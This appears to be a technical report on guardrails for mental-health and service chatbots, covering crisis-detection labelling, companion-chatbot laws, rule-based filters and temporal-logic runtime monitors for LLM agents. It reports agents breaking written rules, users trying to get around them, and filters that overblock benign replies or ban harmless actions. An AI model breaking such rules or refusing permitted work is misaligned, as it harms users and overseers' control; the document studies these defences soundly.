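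The one-flag rule is reasonable for a crisis service, since someone can die if a crisis is missed, but it affects both scores. It counts every conversation the psychologists disagreed about as a risk, which makes high sensitivity harder to reach. High specificity becomes easier, because the only conversations labelled safe are those that no psychologist flagged. With a majority rule, the layer's sensitivity would probably be higher than 0.92 and its specificity lower than 0.85.

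Under the one-flag rule, the target can also depend partly on how many psychologists read a conversation. All five psychologists labelled the conversations for 60 of the 200 profiles, and three labelled the rest. If each psychologist wrongly flagged 5% of safe conversations, independently of the others, the rule would mark 14% of safe conversations as risky with three psychologists and 23% with five.

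Simulated patients may not follow their scripts closely enough for a developer to avoid the problem by taking the script as the truth, for example by counting a conversation as a hint at suicide because the script called for one. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated how openly simulated users disclosed their risk. The ratings matched the scripted level exactly in only a minority of cases, although most mismatches were by one category.

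None of these labels is based on what later happened to a person. Nelson and colleagues cite research in which clinicians detected psychiatric crises only slightly better than chance. A classifier that matched clinicians' judgments perfectly could still miss many of the people who go on to harm themselves.

When trained clinicians would disagree about a message, the best reply is often a direct question, which does little harm if the user is safe and may reveal a danger that was unclear. Areias and colleagues' protocol already asks such questions when a signal is ambiguous. Their headline detection scores don't reflect the value of these questions, because they count only risk or no risk. Clinicians can also reduce disagreement by writing explicit rules before anyone labels a conversation.

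### What the law requires

California's SB 243, a 2025 law, bars companion chatbots from talking to users unless the operator has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol.

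From July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the reports must include the number of crisis referrals but no personal data about users. People injured by a violation of the law can sue.

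New York's companion-chatbot law, as enacted in 2025, imposes a similar duty but explicitly includes detection. The operator's protocol must include reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and must refer the user to crisis services. Because both laws are about companion chatbots, a chatbot that only answers questions about housing benefits would probably fall outside them, even though its users may also be in crisis.

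A classifier connected to a fixed notice can meet most of the referral duty. After a flag, ordinary code can display the hotline and add one to the count for the annual report. Sword Health's layer suits this duty less well, because it leaves the referral to the model and reserves it for cases where danger seems imminent. If a user writes that she sometimes wishes she wouldn't wake up, the protocol may call for a clarifying question first. Psychologists may prefer that reply, but California's law, which doesn't mention imminent danger, requires a referral when a user expresses suicidal ideation. The same problem arises when a user describes self-harm from years ago, because the pass-gate may clear the message as history. An operator could solve this by showing a small crisis notice at a low threshold while the chatbot asks its question.

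The duty to prevent harmful content applies to what the chatbot produces. MindGuard, the Verily filter and Sword Health's layer all check the user's messages, so none would stop a reply that encouraged self-harm after an innocent-looking question. To stop such a reply, an operator also needs a check on the draft, like the Grounded Observer's.

California law requires a protocol but sets no minimum sensitivity for crisis detection. Lawmakers considered third-party audits but replaced them with self-reporting, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. The number of referrals won't show regulators how well a detector works, because a low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the detector missed most of those who were.

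## Turning professional judgement into checkable rules

California's law requires a crisis protocol but leaves the details to the operator, such as whether a reply about self-injury needs a crisis number when the user hasn't mentioned suicide. The operator can ask clinicians these questions and turn their answers into rules. Lyu and colleagues' mental-health filter applies such rules with a fact extractor and ordinary code, a design called extract-then-verify.

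### Four checks

The rules came from two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the research team. The team drafted four checks from published guidelines, and the trainees corrected and finalised them while they labelled 94 user messages:

- The reply must contain 988 or 911 if the message shows signs of a crisis or the conversation is about self-harm.
- The reply must suggest a licensed professional if the user's condition seems moderately severe or worse.
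- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for a medication that it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

Llama 3.3, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters, extracts the facts by answering one question for each. Seven of the sixteen facts are about the message, and the other nine are about the reply. The seven cover four possible crisis signals (thoughts of harm or steps towards it, an acute spike in distress, a mention of lethal means, a question about medication quantities), grades for distress and for impairment in daily life, and the context.

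The first check, an exact text match for 988 and 911, is reliable but very literal. It would pass a reply that said "you don't need to call 911" and fail one that gave only a hotline's name or a British number.

### From facts to verdict

Suppose the woman in the invented exchange about cutting calories mentions her past anorexia in the same message as her question, and the chatbot drafts the reply, "You could start with 300."

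The extractor records the context as disordered eating, with no crisis signal and no impairment. It can't determine her level of distress, so the fail-closed policy sets it to high. The extractor finds a numeric target in the draft, but no crisis number, referral or medication.

The code then sets the severity level to crisis if there is any crisis signal. There is none here, so severity is the higher of the distress and impairment grades, which is high. The draft passes the first check because high is below crisis and the rules don't treat disordered eating as self-harm. It fails the second because it has no referral, passes the third, and fails the fourth because it gives a number. If it had failed only the second, the code would have added a line recommending a professional. But failing the fourth blocks the draft, and blocking takes priority, so the woman gets a fallback message. The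 log lists both failed checks and marks the distress grade as an assumption.

The outcome depends heavily on the context that the extractor records:

| Context | Failed checks | What the woman receives |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered eating | Referral, numeric target | A fallback message |
| Undetermined, so treated as self-harm | Crisis number, referral, numeric target | A fallback message with crisis resources |
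| Neither disordered eating nor self-harm | Referral | The calorie figure, with a line recommending a professional |

The last case is the dangerous one, because the fail-closed policy doesn't apply to a definite answer. The filter examines only one message and one reply, so the extractor could easily get the context wrong if she had mentioned her treatment several turns earlier.

The fourth check can also block good advice. A reply telling her that 1,200 calories a day is too low fails because it contains a number. The trainees kept this strict reading for now.

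### What the solver proves

Lyu and colleagues verified the rules with Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each of seven properties, Z3 searched for a counterexample and found none, which proves that the property holds for every combination of facts. One property is that severity never reaches crisis without a crisis signal. Another is that a conversation about disordered eating never requires a crisis number unless severity reaches crisis. A separate program confirmed that each of the 393,216 valid combinations of facts produces exactly one verdict.

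That second program could also have established the seven properties, because there are so few combinations. The solver is most useful when a clinician changes a rule, because the clinician can find out within seconds whether the change broke another rule.

The proofs start from the facts and don't show whether those facts are true. All three rows of the table above apply the rules correctly.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) gives some idea of how reliable such facts are. Lyu and Rahmani developed the method to label training data, and compared the same Llama model's answers about 200 prompts with the majority view of six people. The model agreed with the majority every time on whether a prompt was about fiction, but only 76% of the time on whether it asked for step-by-step instructions. All 43 of its errors on that question were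 false positives.

For eight of the 200 prompts, the model refused or offered emotional support instead of answering the questions. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm. Extraction failed for more than a third of those 22 prompts, where a crisis guardrail matters most. The guardrail uses different questions and repeats them after a failure, so its failure rate may be lower. Lyu and colleagues excluded answers that still couldn't be processed, but a live service would need to treat failed extraction as an alarm because it can't exclude a user.

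### The comparison with an LLM judge

To compare the filter with an LLM judge, Lyu and colleagues gave the same Llama model the full text of the rules and asked it to judge 294 messages, each with one chatbot reply. The judge and the filter agreed in only 104 cases (35.4%). The judge gave identical answers in three repeated runs, so random variation doesn't explain the disagreement.

| | Extracted facts and rules | LLM judge |
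|---|---|---|
| Crisis number reported missing, in 65 replies that contained one | 0 | 55 |
| False crisis alarms, in 81 cases without a violation | 39 (48.1%) | 23 (28.4%) |
| Missed violations of the crisis-number rule, of 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Blocked replies, in 50 benign cases | 22 | 4 |
| Verdicts that varied over three runs with random sampling, of 294 | 37 | 30 |
| Time per case | 14.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |

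The filter's zero in the first row comes from the text match, which the judge didn't have. However, in 54 of the judge's 55 errors, the same model, used as an extractor, had correctly answered that the reply contained a recognised crisis resource. The model could find the resource when asked directly but didn't apply that information when judging the whole reply. This is good evidence for asking a model smaller questions.

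The judge was also hindered by having to give its verdict without writing out reasons. It reported 106 violations of the fourth check. Lyu's team examined 20 of these and found that 19 of the replies contained neither a numeric target nor an affirmation of the behaviour. When the judge could write out its reasons, it reported only 35 violations of this check, but its errors about crisis numbers hardly changed.

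The filter's false alarms are a serious problem in their own right. Lyu and colleagues attribute them to caution, but the fail-closed policy explains very few of them. If the filter had treated every undetermined fact as harmless, only 2 of the 294 verdicts would have changed. At least 20 of the 22 false alarms therefore came from facts that the extractor stated outright, presumably because it found distress or self-harm that wasn't there.

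### The cost of the fail-closed policy

The policy blocked many more replies on a second set of 500 prompts, taken from a benchmark of health questions that sound risky but that most of a panel of guard models had rated harmless. The filter at first blocked 30 of the replies (6.0%), then 80 (16.0%) after the team revised the rules and reworded the extraction questions.

The revision included a narrower definition of acute distress, meant to reduce false alarms. The revised version raised fewer false alarms on the trainees' labelled messages. Specificity for crisis signals rose from 27.6% to 60.5%, while sensitivity fell from 94.4% to 83.3% (from 17 to 15 of 18 messages). But on the new prompts, the extractor left acute distress undetermined in 56 cases. The policy counted each one as a crisis, and the filter blocked all 56 replies.

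The filter stores the facts it extracts, so the team could trace the cause. They applied the old rules to the new facts and got 74 blocked replies, so changes in extraction produced 44 of the 50 extra blocks and changes in the rules produced 6. An LLM judge's verdicts cannot be broken down this way. The stored facts made the problem easy to diagnose, but only after it had happened.

The filter also added a referral line to 364 of the replies it didn't block, in 359 cases because the extractor hadn't assigned a definite grade for distress or impairment. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unchanged. Users would probably learn to ignore a line that appears under almost three-quarters of replies.

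Other policies would have given very different results with the same facts. If the filter had treated undetermined facts as harmless, it would have blocked 24 replies and left 471 unchanged. If staff had reviewed every case with an undetermined fact, they would have had to review 431 of the 500. These figures don't show which policy is safest, because the prompts were mostly harmless. The trainees kept the fail-closed policy after seeing its drawbacks, though Lyu and colleagues say they have no evidence on whether it catches crises that the alternatives would miss.

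Using one default for every undetermined fact seems too crude. An undetermined crisis signal could prompt the chatbot to ask a direct question, while an undetermined distress grade could count as mild. The extraction prompt also didn't specify whether a lack of evidence means "none" or "undetermined", so clearer instructions might solve much of the problem, though nobody has tested this yet.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the filter is "not ready for deployment to users". Its fallback messages are also placeholders that the trainees have not yet approved.

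### A specification language for experts

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, designed a specification language called ESL so that experts with little programming experience could write the rules themselves. An ESL rule is an if-then statement, and each term in it has a definition in ordinary English. Singapore's ban on chewing gum on railway premises becomes:

InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x)

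A rule can be written as a logical statement, such as "If person x is on railway premises, then x is not (¬) chewing gum." A language model reads a description of events and marks each term, here "on railway premises" and "chewing gum", as true, false or unknown for each person. If Alex is chewing gum on a train, both terms are true for Alex, so Alex has broken the rule.

The program draws inferences by forward chaining. It takes each rule whose conditions are all true, adds the rule's conclusion to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. Here it concludes that Alex isn't chewing gum, which contradicts what the model extracted, so it reports a violation.

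If a conclusion is new and contradicts nothing, the RvLLM system can turn it into a follow-up question. Suppose a model claims that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. RvLLM can apply the rule that multiplying both numbers by the same positive number keeps their order, and infer from the claim that 151.2 is greater than 152. It then asks the model whether this is true. If the model answers no, it has contradicted itself. This method can expose an error even when the right answer isn't available, but it would miss the error if the model made the same mistake again in its reply.

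RvLLM is only a monitor. If a rule's condition is unknown, the version for the railway rules doesn't apply the rule and raises no alarm, whereas Lyu and colleagues' filter handles missing information in the opposite way.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on three tasks:

1. **Railway violations.** Thirteen models looked for violations in 304 scenarios, of which 280 contained one. Adding RvLLM raised sensitivity by 15.7 to 50.2 percentage points, for example from 57.7% to 81.1% for GPT-4.1. Specificity fell for six of the models, by up to 17.4 points.
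2. **Comparing numbers.** Each model answered 100 questions. RvLLM missed only four wrong answers across all the models, but it also flagged 14 correct ones. With one small model, extraction failed on all 100 questions.
3. **Solving inequalities.** The models solved 40 school exam questions, and RvLLM checked their working against three specifications. It caught at most 52.2% of any model's wrong solutions.

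The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the team counted a violation as found if either the model or RvLLM flagged it. Under that rule, sensitivity couldn't fall and specificity couldn't rise. Almost any second check would have raised sensitivity too. The scenarios also contained far more violations than ordinary use would, which makes false alarms seem less important than they are.

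RvLLM's results on the inequality task depended heavily on the extractor. One model produced 23 wrong solutions, 15 of which contained errors that the specifications covered. Using the same specifications and solutions, RvLLM caught 12 with DeepSeek-V3 as the extractor and 5 with a smaller Qwen model.

A research scientist took three days to encode 31 of the 53 railway regulations. That is a modest effort for rules that rarely change, but the study doesn't show that a lawyer or a railway official could have done it. The gum ban is also unusually clear. A term such as "encourages food restriction" can also be defined in English, but people would disagree much more often about when it applies.

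### Auditability and accuracy

Making verdicts inspectable does not always reduce accuracy, although Lyu and colleagues' results could suggest that it does. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checked five non-disclosure agreements against 95 guidelines from a company's playbook, and the company's lawyers verified the correct answers. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 was right 75.8% of the time, worse than the 86.5% it would have scored by approving everything. With extracted facts and coded rules, the same model reached 93.4%. Its answers were also more consistent, with 92.1% of decisions correct in all ten repeated runs.

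Part of the improvement came from clearer rules. When Malik and colleagues added a more precise version of each guideline to the prompt, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4% without any extraction or code. A service that can't build a full system could still benefit from making its experts' rules more precise.

The design probably works better for contracts because the relevant facts are in the text. For example, the extractor can check whether a clause gives someone ten days to confirm a disclosure in writing. A message to a support chatbot rarely states how distressed its writer is, so splitting up the question still leaves the extractor to make the difficult judgement. Many questions in legal information and public services, such as whether an income is below a limit or a deadline has passed, are closer to the contract case.

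Stronger models may reduce the accuracy advantage of coded rules. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.0% working from the original policy text, compared with 87.1% for PolicyGuard running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of about three decisions in 160. If the gap keeps shrinking, the main reasons to use coded rules will be that their verdicts are repeatable and people can inspect them. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether such records help an independent auditor find errors.

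### Who writes the rules, and how many experts it takes

The two trainees in Lyu and colleagues' study agreed on the exact severity of only 59 of the 94 messages. Under a procedure both had accepted beforehand, the more experienced trainee's label prevailed in 52 cases where they differed on something. That trainee's written answers also settled four open questions about the rules. One answer, that conversations about self-injury require a crisis number even without suicidal intent, alone changed the verdict in 42 of the 294 test cases.

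Two people are too few to reveal the range of professional opinion. If one clinician in five holds a particular view, a randomly chosen panel of two has a 36% chance of including at least one person who holds it, while a panel of ten has an 89% chance.

But adding experts doesn't settle their disagreements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute calibration session. Reliability for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 means that all variation in the ratings came from differences between the replies. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed. These figures may exaggerate the disagreement, because the measure is low whenever most replies are of similar quality.

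One disagreement was clearly about principle. On the scale for professional boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because they didn't remind the user that an AI, not a professional, had written them. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2.

By the standard formula for averaged ratings, it would take about 42 psychiatrists to raise reliability on this scale to 0.80. Their average would still be a compromise between those who require the reminder that a reply comes from an AI and those who don't. Writing the requirement as a rule makes the issue much simpler, because an extractor can easily check whether the reminder is there and the service only has to decide whether to require it. A service therefore needs enough experts to reveal such disagreements, and someone with the authority to settle them.

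Specific questions also help experts agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, clinicians rated conversations using a form with 30 defined items, and their agreement was 0.77. An LLM judge using the same items agreed with their consensus at 0.81, which suggests that Lyu and colleagues' judge did badly partly because it had to answer everything at once. But the clinicians trained together and all worked for Spring Health, whose staff developed the form. Their agreement shows that people can apply the form consistently, but it doesn't show whether clinicians elsewhere would accept its standards. The developers did consult more widely, including by taking comments from people who had experienced suicidal thoughts.

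Experts may also write better rules if they can try them out. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, observed nine mental-health experts in 19 workshops with OpenAI and found that they wanted to test draft rules on a model straight away. The team built an editor for this and tried it with 22 mental-health and legal experts in eight small groups. The groups produced more new ideas with it than with a simpler tool, including more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert. The team judged novelty against existing AI policies, so the result doesn't show that the rules would make a chatbot safer.

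Clinicians who write the rules also have less control than it seems. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the trainees decided the rules, but the research team worded the extraction questions. The change in wording accounted for most of the extra blocking. Clinicians would need to approve those questions too, after comparing the extractor's answers with their own on real messages.

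## Rules about order and timing

Some of a service's rules are about the order of events. A benefits chatbot should confirm who someone is before it opens their record, and a support chatbot shouldn't end a conversation while a disclosure of suicidal intent is unanswered. Lyu and colleagues' filter can't apply either rule, because it examines only one message and one reply. A guardrail for such rules needs a record of earlier events and an exact way to state what that record must contain.

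The second part comes from temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Engineers now also use it to monitor business processes, for example to check that every valid invoice leads to a payment.

### A rule that looks back

The past-time version of temporal logic describes a recorded sequence of events, which engineers call a trace. Each event has labels that are true or false, such as *crisis* for a message that discloses a danger and *resource* for a reply that offers a crisis line. A few operators look back along the trace:

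- "Previously *crisis*" is true if the event just before this one was a crisis disclosure.
- "Once *crisis*" is true if this event or any earlier one was a crisis disclosure.
- "A since B" is true if B was true at some event and A has been true at every event after it.

Suppose a service adopts the rule that the system may not close a conversation if the user has disclosed a crisis and the system has offered no resource since. In temporal logic, whenever *close* is true, "(not *resource*) since *crisis*" must be false. The operator "once" would be too weak, because a single crisis number given early in the conversation would satisfy "once *resource*" after every later disclosure.

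To apply this rule, a monitor doesn't have to reread the conversation. It stores one bit, p, which starts at 0 and changes with each event t:

p(t) = crisis(t) or (not resource(t) and p(t−1))

A disclosure sets the bit to 1, a resource sets it back to 0, and any other event leaves it unchanged. The monitor reports a violation when close(t) and p(t) are both true. It does the same amount of work per event, however long the conversation gets.

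In this invented trace, a woman contacts a benefits chatbot about a payment that has stopped:

| t | Event | Labels that are true | p(t) | p(t) if the extractor misses the crisis at event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She writes that without the money she sees no reason to go on | crisis | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line | resource | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | She writes that the line was busy and she will end her life tonight | crisis | 1 | 0 |
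| 4 | The chatbot explains how to appeal the decision | none | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | The system closes the conversation | close | 1, violation | 0, no violation |

Closing a conversation is the service's own action, so a safety filter can use the same bit, p, to control it. Before the system closes a conversation, code checks p. If p is 1, the code blocks the closure and sends the approved crisis message, which sets p to 0. The service therefore always has a permitted action. The guarantee covers only closures that pass through the check, so developers need to route automatic time-outs through it too. It doesn't cover users who close the window themselves.

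The rule would also let the system send the number and close the conversation a second later. A stricter version could let the system close the conversation only if the user has sent a message since the last resource, which would at least give her a chance to say that the line was busy.

### Separate events for the message and the reply

Suppose the log stored each message together with its reply. Both *crisis* and *resource* would then be true in the first entry, and the formula would set p to 1 because a crisis alone is enough. If the woman thanked the chatbot and the system closed the conversation, the monitor would report a violation even though she had received the number.

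A developer could change the formula so that a resource always takes priority over a disclosure. But if a user made a second disclosure just after the reply and the log recorded both in the same entry, the earlier resource would cancel the later disclosure. The rule depends on which came first, and a combined entry doesn't record that.

When the message and the reply are separate events, the guardrail can also act between them. The log records who did what, so if the woman types a crisis number herself, for example to say that nobody answered, it isn't counted as a resource the system offered her.

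### What one wrong label does

The last column of the trace shows what happens when the extractor misses the disclosure at event 3. The monitor applies the rule correctly to a false record and lets the system close the conversation. The monitor cannot correct the error itself, because p stays at 0 until the extractor recognises another disclosure. The verdict would also be wrong if the extractor mistook the appeals office's phone number at event 4 for a crisis line.

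Most single errors in this trace are harmless, though. The four messages have eight *crisis* and *resource* labels, and changing any one of the other six doesn't change the final verdict. Missing the first disclosure doesn't matter, for example, because the second one sets the bit again. The average accuracy of the labels is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the verdicts, and a developer should measure the verdicts directly, on whole conversations. The labels that matter most are those for the last disclosure and the replies after it. A monitor that used Areias and colleagues' crisis layer as its extractor would miss a disclosure like the one at event 3 about 43% of the time.

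TemporalGuard, which Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented at the SAIV conference in 2026, uses past-time logic to monitor chatbots. According to *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), it treats a conversation as a trace, turns the messages into true-or-false statements, and checks them against past-time policies. Like the one-bit monitor's verdicts, its verdicts can be only as accurate as those statements.

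### Monitors compared with LLM judges

A service could instead give a language model the whole log and ask whether the system broke the rule. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) compares this with a method called TRAC, in which a language model only labels each event and ordinary code applies the rule to the labels.

TRAC uses the future-time version of temporal logic, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". After each event, the code rewrites the rule as whatever remains to be satisfied. For example, if an agent must pick something up and later put it down, only "eventually put it down" remains after the agent picks it up. The verdict is "violated" if what remains is impossible, "satisfied" if nothing remains, and open otherwise. Alamdari and colleagues prove that with a perfect labeller, no later event could reverse a verdict of "violated"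 or "satisfied".

Researchers tested TRAC with language-model agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal in a text game and took measurements in a science game. The rules concerned order and timing, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 or examining an item immediately after taking it. TRAC and the LLM judges had to find every violation in the same logs.

TRAC matched or beat the largest models working as judges, even when it used small models as labellers. Giving some judges the correct labels for every step didn't reliably improve their scores, so their main difficulty seems to have been following the sequence of steps.

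The labellers were 98% to 99% accurate in the science game and 87% to 99% accurate in the cooking game, but only 77% to 79% accurate in the truck task. All six labellers, from a small Qwen model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, had similar scores on the truck task, so the task itself was probably the cause. Some of its facts, such as whether a space in the truck is free, depend on earlier actions and are hard to determine from a single step, as is true of many facts about a conversation.

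The scoring probably favoured TRAC somewhat. The answer key came from running the same monitor on perfect labels, so TRAC could lose points only through labelling errors. The monitor also restarts each rule after a violation. If a rule allows a package to be loaded at most once and an agent loads it three times, the monitor counts one violation, because the third loading is the first since the restart. A judge could reasonably report two violations and lose a point. Alamdari and colleagues don't measure how often this happened.

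#### Where the judges lose track

A second experiment avoided the problem of restarts because each model only had to determine whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. The traces were lists of random observations, such as a red oval alongside a deer, so the models couldn't use their training to predict what would come next. Half the traces satisfied the rule, so random guessing would score 50%.

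Alamdari and colleagues tested models on a simple rule, that A must happen and B must happen at some later point, and varied the distance between A and B from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at about ten steps, and their accuracy fell almost to chance. If each message and each reply is logged as a separate step, ten steps is only five exchanges. The strongest models handled the simple rule well, but on rules with many branches they got worse as the distance grew. Accuracy also fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step contained more facts.

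The listed models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. They also had no tools, and a model that could write and run a short program might avoid the problem by building its own monitor. For a rule as short as the one about closing a conversation, one line of code is always correct when the labels are correct, so there is little reason to use a judge for that step.

### Predicting a violation by sampling

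A monitor that reports a violation after the system has closed the conversation is too late to help. Alamdari and colleagues therefore extended TRAC to estimate what will happen next. At each step, the agent's model generates several possible continuations, and the monitor runs on each one. The share that ends in a violation is the estimated risk. Other predictors calculate the risk from a Markov chain, a table of how likely each state is to follow another. In the experiments, TRAC looked three steps ahead and intervened when the risk passed a threshold, in one of three ways:

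- **Resampling.** The agent's model writes five candidate outputs, and the system uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **A reminder.** The system adds what remains of the rule to the prompt, in ordinary language.
- **Substitution.** A second copy of the model, with instructions to follow the rules and nothing about the task, chooses the next step.

The agents' prompts repeated the rules at every step, but the agents still broke some. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three interventions lowered the violation rate, and the agents did about as well on their tasks as before. This is a lenient standard, because a service has to pick its method in advance. Each method ran 40 times per environment.

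In these games the agent causes most of what happens, so sampling its own outputs gives a fair forecast. In a conversation the user and the system take turns, so the system would have to simulate the user as well.

### Rules on actions

Events are much easier to label when they are actions in a computer system. For example, an agent, which is a language model that can call tools, might call a function to open a record or file a claim. Each call has a name and definite arguments that code can read exactly.

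*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules about an agent's actions. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's main example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The system can also stop the agent, run an action the developer chose in advance, or have the model reconsider its plan. A benefits office could write a similar rule that requires a caseworker's approval before an agent files a claim with new bank details.

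The researchers tested the rules on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. For the coding agent, they used 750 risky instructions of 25 types and reviewed the flagged programs themselves.

| Coding agent | Programs |
|---|---|
| Written in response to the 750 instructions | 422 |
| Flagged by a rule | 333 |
| Flagged, but harmless on review, so allowed to run | 58 |
| Flagged and stopped | 275 |

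In two of the 25 categories, the agent wrote 58 programs that did not contain the fault in question, and the rules correctly ignored them. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of over 90%. But about one flag in six was a false alarm that a person had to find.

The household robot agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without the rules and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules by hand for the types of hazard in the test, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the rules would handle hazards the researchers hadn't thought of.

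Checking the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent and 1.1 for the robot, compared with average runs of 25.4 and 9.8 seconds. Loading the rules took another 1.4 milliseconds. These times don't include the response, which can take far longer if the system has to wait for a person or another model call.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun also had OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, write the rules. For the robot, those rules had 95.6% precision and 71.0% recall. o1 turned the guideline not to pour liquids where they could do damage into a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another rule didn't cover a kettle full of wine on a stove. An expert would need to review such rules, and could easily miss a gap that appears only in an unusual case.

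#### Rules that depend on earlier actions

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) classes AgentSpec among the guardrails that check only the current call. People mostly use it that way, but it can do more. A condition in AgentSpec is a Python function, and AgentSpec's formal definition gives that function access to the whole trajectory, so a programmer could write the one-bit update by hand. However, AgentSpec has no operator such as "since", so the programmer has to write and test the bookkeeping for every rule.

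Many rules about records also depend on whose record is involved. If a monitor records only whether the caller has passed the identity check, an agent could check Ms Adams's identity and then open Mr Brown's file. The rule must require that the owner of each record has passed the check before the agent opens it. First-order monitors such as DejaVu can check such rules against recorded events because they keep track of which person each event concerned.

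When a service divides its work among several agents, "previously" also becomes ambiguous. The agent that files a claim may not know that another agent has already flagged a problem with it. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) limits each agent's rules to events that could have reached it, directly or through messages from other agents. The paper includes a proof that the monitor is correct, checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

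### Checking a call as the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about both order and identity. A rule can require that a tool call be preceded by another call, require that it be followed by another, or limit the arguments of every call to a tool. In one example, set in a simulated shop, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer, the lookup succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks ownership by querying the shop's database through functions that the developers provide.

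When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and checks with a logic solver whether the extended trace would still obey the rules. If it wouldn't, Agent-C blocks the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the start of the rejected call and have the model write a different one, keeping the earlier text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders the token probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt to get a new call. After a set number of failures, it records an error that the model can read at the next step.

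Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on retail and airline customer service, including cases where malicious users tried to get around the rules. Conformance measures how well the agent's tool calls follow the written policy. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly while following the policy.

| Measure | No guardrail | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% |
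| Conformance, GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% |
| Conformance, average of the open-weight models | 37.8% | 100% |
| Utility, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Utility, GPT-5 | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| Utility, Qwen3-32B on retail tasks | 25.5% | 53.3% |

For the open-weight models, average conformance was 82.3% with AgentSpec and 73.8% with DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's output against written policies. On retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard lowered utility to 9.6%, well below the result with no guardrail. Agent-C didn't have this problem, probably because it helps the model find a permitted call after rejecting a bad one. The gains in utility come partly from how utility is defined, though, since a task completed in breach of the policy counts as a failure.

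The extra computation depends on how often the model proposes a forbidden call. Querying the solver for every call usually takes much less computation than generating text. After each rejection, the model has to generate more text, and commercial models have to process the entire prompt again, which takes more computation as the conversation gets longer.

### What "100% conformance" covers

The perfect score follows almost directly from Agent-C's design. Agent-C blocks any call that breaks the written rules, so such a call can run only if the code has a fault. The experiments confirm that the software works and show that agents can still finish tasks under it, but they can't show that the written rules capture the shop's policy.

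One example rule in Agent-C is looser than the shop policy it comes from, and another is stricter. The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The first rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card" and doesn't itself check whose card it is. Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, but unless another check intervenes, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as compliant. The policy also lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and postcode. The second rule accepts only the email lookup, so as written it would turn away customers who give a name and postcode.

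The policy itself can also be weak. Anyone who knows a customer's email address could pass that identity check, which may be tolerable for a digital camera order but not for a medical record.

The score also leaves out everything the agent says. An agent that wrongly told a claimant she had no right to appeal would break no rule, because it made no tool call. In most health and advice services, the agent's words are the main source of harm. A service could add labels for what the agent says, but then it would have to rely on a fact extractor again.

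*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, points out that blocking an action can also lead an agent to take another unsafe one.

### Duties that have no deadline

A liveness rule requires that something eventually happen, such as the system offering a resource after a crisis disclosure. If the system hasn't offered one after ten replies, or however long the conversation runs, a monitor can't report a violation, because the system could still do so later. Blocking bad events can't enforce this rule, because it doesn't make the system offer a resource.

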